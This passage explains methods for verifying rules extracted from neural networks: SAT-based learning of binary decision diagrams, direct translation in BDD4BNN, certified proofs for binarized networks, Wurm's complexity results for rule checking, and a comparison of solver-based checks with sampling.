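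A method published in 2019 uses a SAT solver as the oracle that Angluin's framework requires. Its hypotheses are *ordered binary decision diagrams*, which are like decision trees that always test the features in the same order and merge identical branches. Such a diagram resembles an automaton that reads the feature values one by one, so a learner similar to L* can find it.

1. The learner asks membership queries and proposes a diagram h.
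2. It writes the formula "x lies in the region under study, and h(x) ≠ f(x)".
3. The SAT solver searches for an x that makes the formula true. If it finds one, x is a counterexample, and the learner continues.
4. If the solver proves that there is no such x, h equals the network on the whole region, and the learner stops.

This keeps the learning exact, so the guarantee doesn't need ε, δ or D. As with trees of unlimited size, realizability is automatic, but the diagram may be far too large to read.

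The method handled only very small networks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compare it with their own tool, which translates each neuron into a small diagram and combines these into a diagram of the whole network, without learning from queries. The networks in their experiments classify images of handwritten digits in which each pixel is either black or white, and the region usually consists of all images that differ from a given one in at most six pixels.

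| Method | Network | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning with a SAT solver (2019) | 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons | up to 6 changed pixels | 403 seconds |
| Direct translation | 64 inputs, 10 hidden neurons | up to 6 changed pixels | 3 seconds |
| Direct translation | 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons | up to 6 changed pixels | 4 minutes |
| Direct translation | 36 inputs, 25 hidden neurons | all inputs | 3 hours |
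| Direct translation | 64 inputs, 10 hidden neurons | all inputs | unfinished after 8 hours |

With 64 pixels, about 83 million images differ from a given one in at most six places. At a million images per second, trying them all would take 83 seconds, less than the 2019 method needed. With 784 pixels, there are about 3.2 · 10^14 such images, and trying them all would take ten years. Direct translation took four minutes, so it is practical for larger inputs where brute force is not.

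Covering every possible input is much harder. The network with 36 inputs recognized only 27% of the digits correctly, and building its diagrams still took about 153 million nodes. Diagrams this large are not useful for reading, but a program can use them to count exactly how many inputs receive a given answer. If a second diagram represents a short rule set, the same kind of count gives the rule set's exact error under the uniform distribution.

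Solvers have improved since then, but they can contain mistakes too. Yang, Tan and colleagues report in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* that verification tools for more general networks handle much larger models but have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions. Their solver for binarized networks therefore writes out a proof that a separate program checks. In their tests on whether small changes to an input can alter a network's answer, it produced checked results for 99% of the yes/no questions and 86% of the counting questions, compared with 62% and 4% for the best earlier methods. They also found a bug in their solver while developing the checker.

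### How hard the proof can get

An analyst who already has a rule doesn't need to learn a diagram. To check "nurse → she", a solver only has to look for an input with the occupation nurse on which the network answers "he". Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies how hard such checks are in the worst case, for four types of rule:

- *Propositional* rules limit individual inputs, as in "if age is between 30 and 40, the score is above 0.5".
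- *Oblique* rules can combine inputs, as in "if income is more than twice the debt, the score is above 0.5".
- *M-of-n* rules require a certain number of conditions to hold.
- *Monotonicity* rules describe the effect of a change, as in "a higher income never lowers the score".

For networks of ReLU units, checking a rule of any of these types is coNP-complete, as is comparing two ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Wurm proves matching results for networks of on/off threshold units whose weights are −1, 0 or 1. For these networks, propositional and oblique rules are the same. Simpler rules or units therefore don't make the check easy in general.

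A false rule always has a short disproof, which for a threshold network is an input that breaks the rule. The inputs of a ReLU network are real numbers, which could take many digits to write down, so Wurm's disproof lists which units are active and which of the rule's inequalities hold. Once these are known, the remaining conditions on the input are linear, and a standard algorithm can quickly confirm that a matching input exists.

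Wurm shows that the check is hard by encoding a logical formula in a ReLU network, as in the proof about comparing networks. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is then true exactly when the formula can't be satisfied. This rule fits on one line, so keeping rules short enough to read doesn't make them easy to check.

Wurm also considers rule sets without a particular network. For propositional, oblique or m-of-n rules, it is coNP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey the whole set, and also whether the rules determine the output for every input. Both questions are easy for monotonicity rules. Any network with a constant output obeys all of them, so they never contradict each other and never determine the output.

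Another of Wurm's theorems shows that if a finite set of propositional, oblique and m-of-n rules determines a ReLU network's output everywhere, that output must be constant. Otherwise there is a small region where the output varies, and one can shift the output values around slightly inside it without breaking any rule. The theorem concerns numerical outputs, and rules can still match exactly which class a network chooses. This is possible because a ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many pieces with straight boundaries, though there may be far too many pieces for the rules to be readable.

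### Which check suits which network

Sampling needs only the network's outputs, whereas a SAT solver needs the weights and an exact description of how the network computes. Sampling therefore works the same way for a recurrent network, a transformer or a model that an analyst can reach only over the internet.

The analyst can also calculate in advance how many runs of the network sampling will take. A Hoeffding estimate with γ = δ = 0.05 takes 600, whatever the size of the network, although each run takes more computation on a larger one. A solver's running time, by contrast, is hard to predict and can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Yang and colleagues describe existing SAT-based methods as limited to hundreds of neurons and a few layers, although one solver with built-in support for binarized neurons has handled thousands of neurons, without producing checkable proofs.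 If a solver runs out of time, the analyst learns nothing about the rules, whereas an unfinished sample still supports a weaker bound if the analyst has planned for one.

A proof is most valuable when a rare exception matters. For the network with 22 inputs that outputs 1 on a single combination, random tests need millions of draws to find the exception to "always 0". A solver can check in one query whether any combination makes the network output 1, and with only 22 inputs it will probably finish quickly if the network is small and binarized.

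But a solver treats every input in its region as equally important. It rejects a rule set that fails on one meaningless pattern of pixels just as it rejects one that fails on half of all real images, and its counterexample doesn't show which happened. The analyst can exclude meaningless inputs only by describing the region precisely, which is easy for "at most six changed pixels" and very hard for "looks like a handwritten digit". Sampling avoids this problem if real images are available, because the analyst can draw from them without defining what makes an image realistic.

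The two checks can also be combined. A solver can search for counterexamples while the rules are still changing, much as Weiss and colleagues searched through the states of recurrent networks. A fresh sample can then test the finished rules. If one rule matters more than the others, the solver can try to prove only that rule, while the sample tests the rest.
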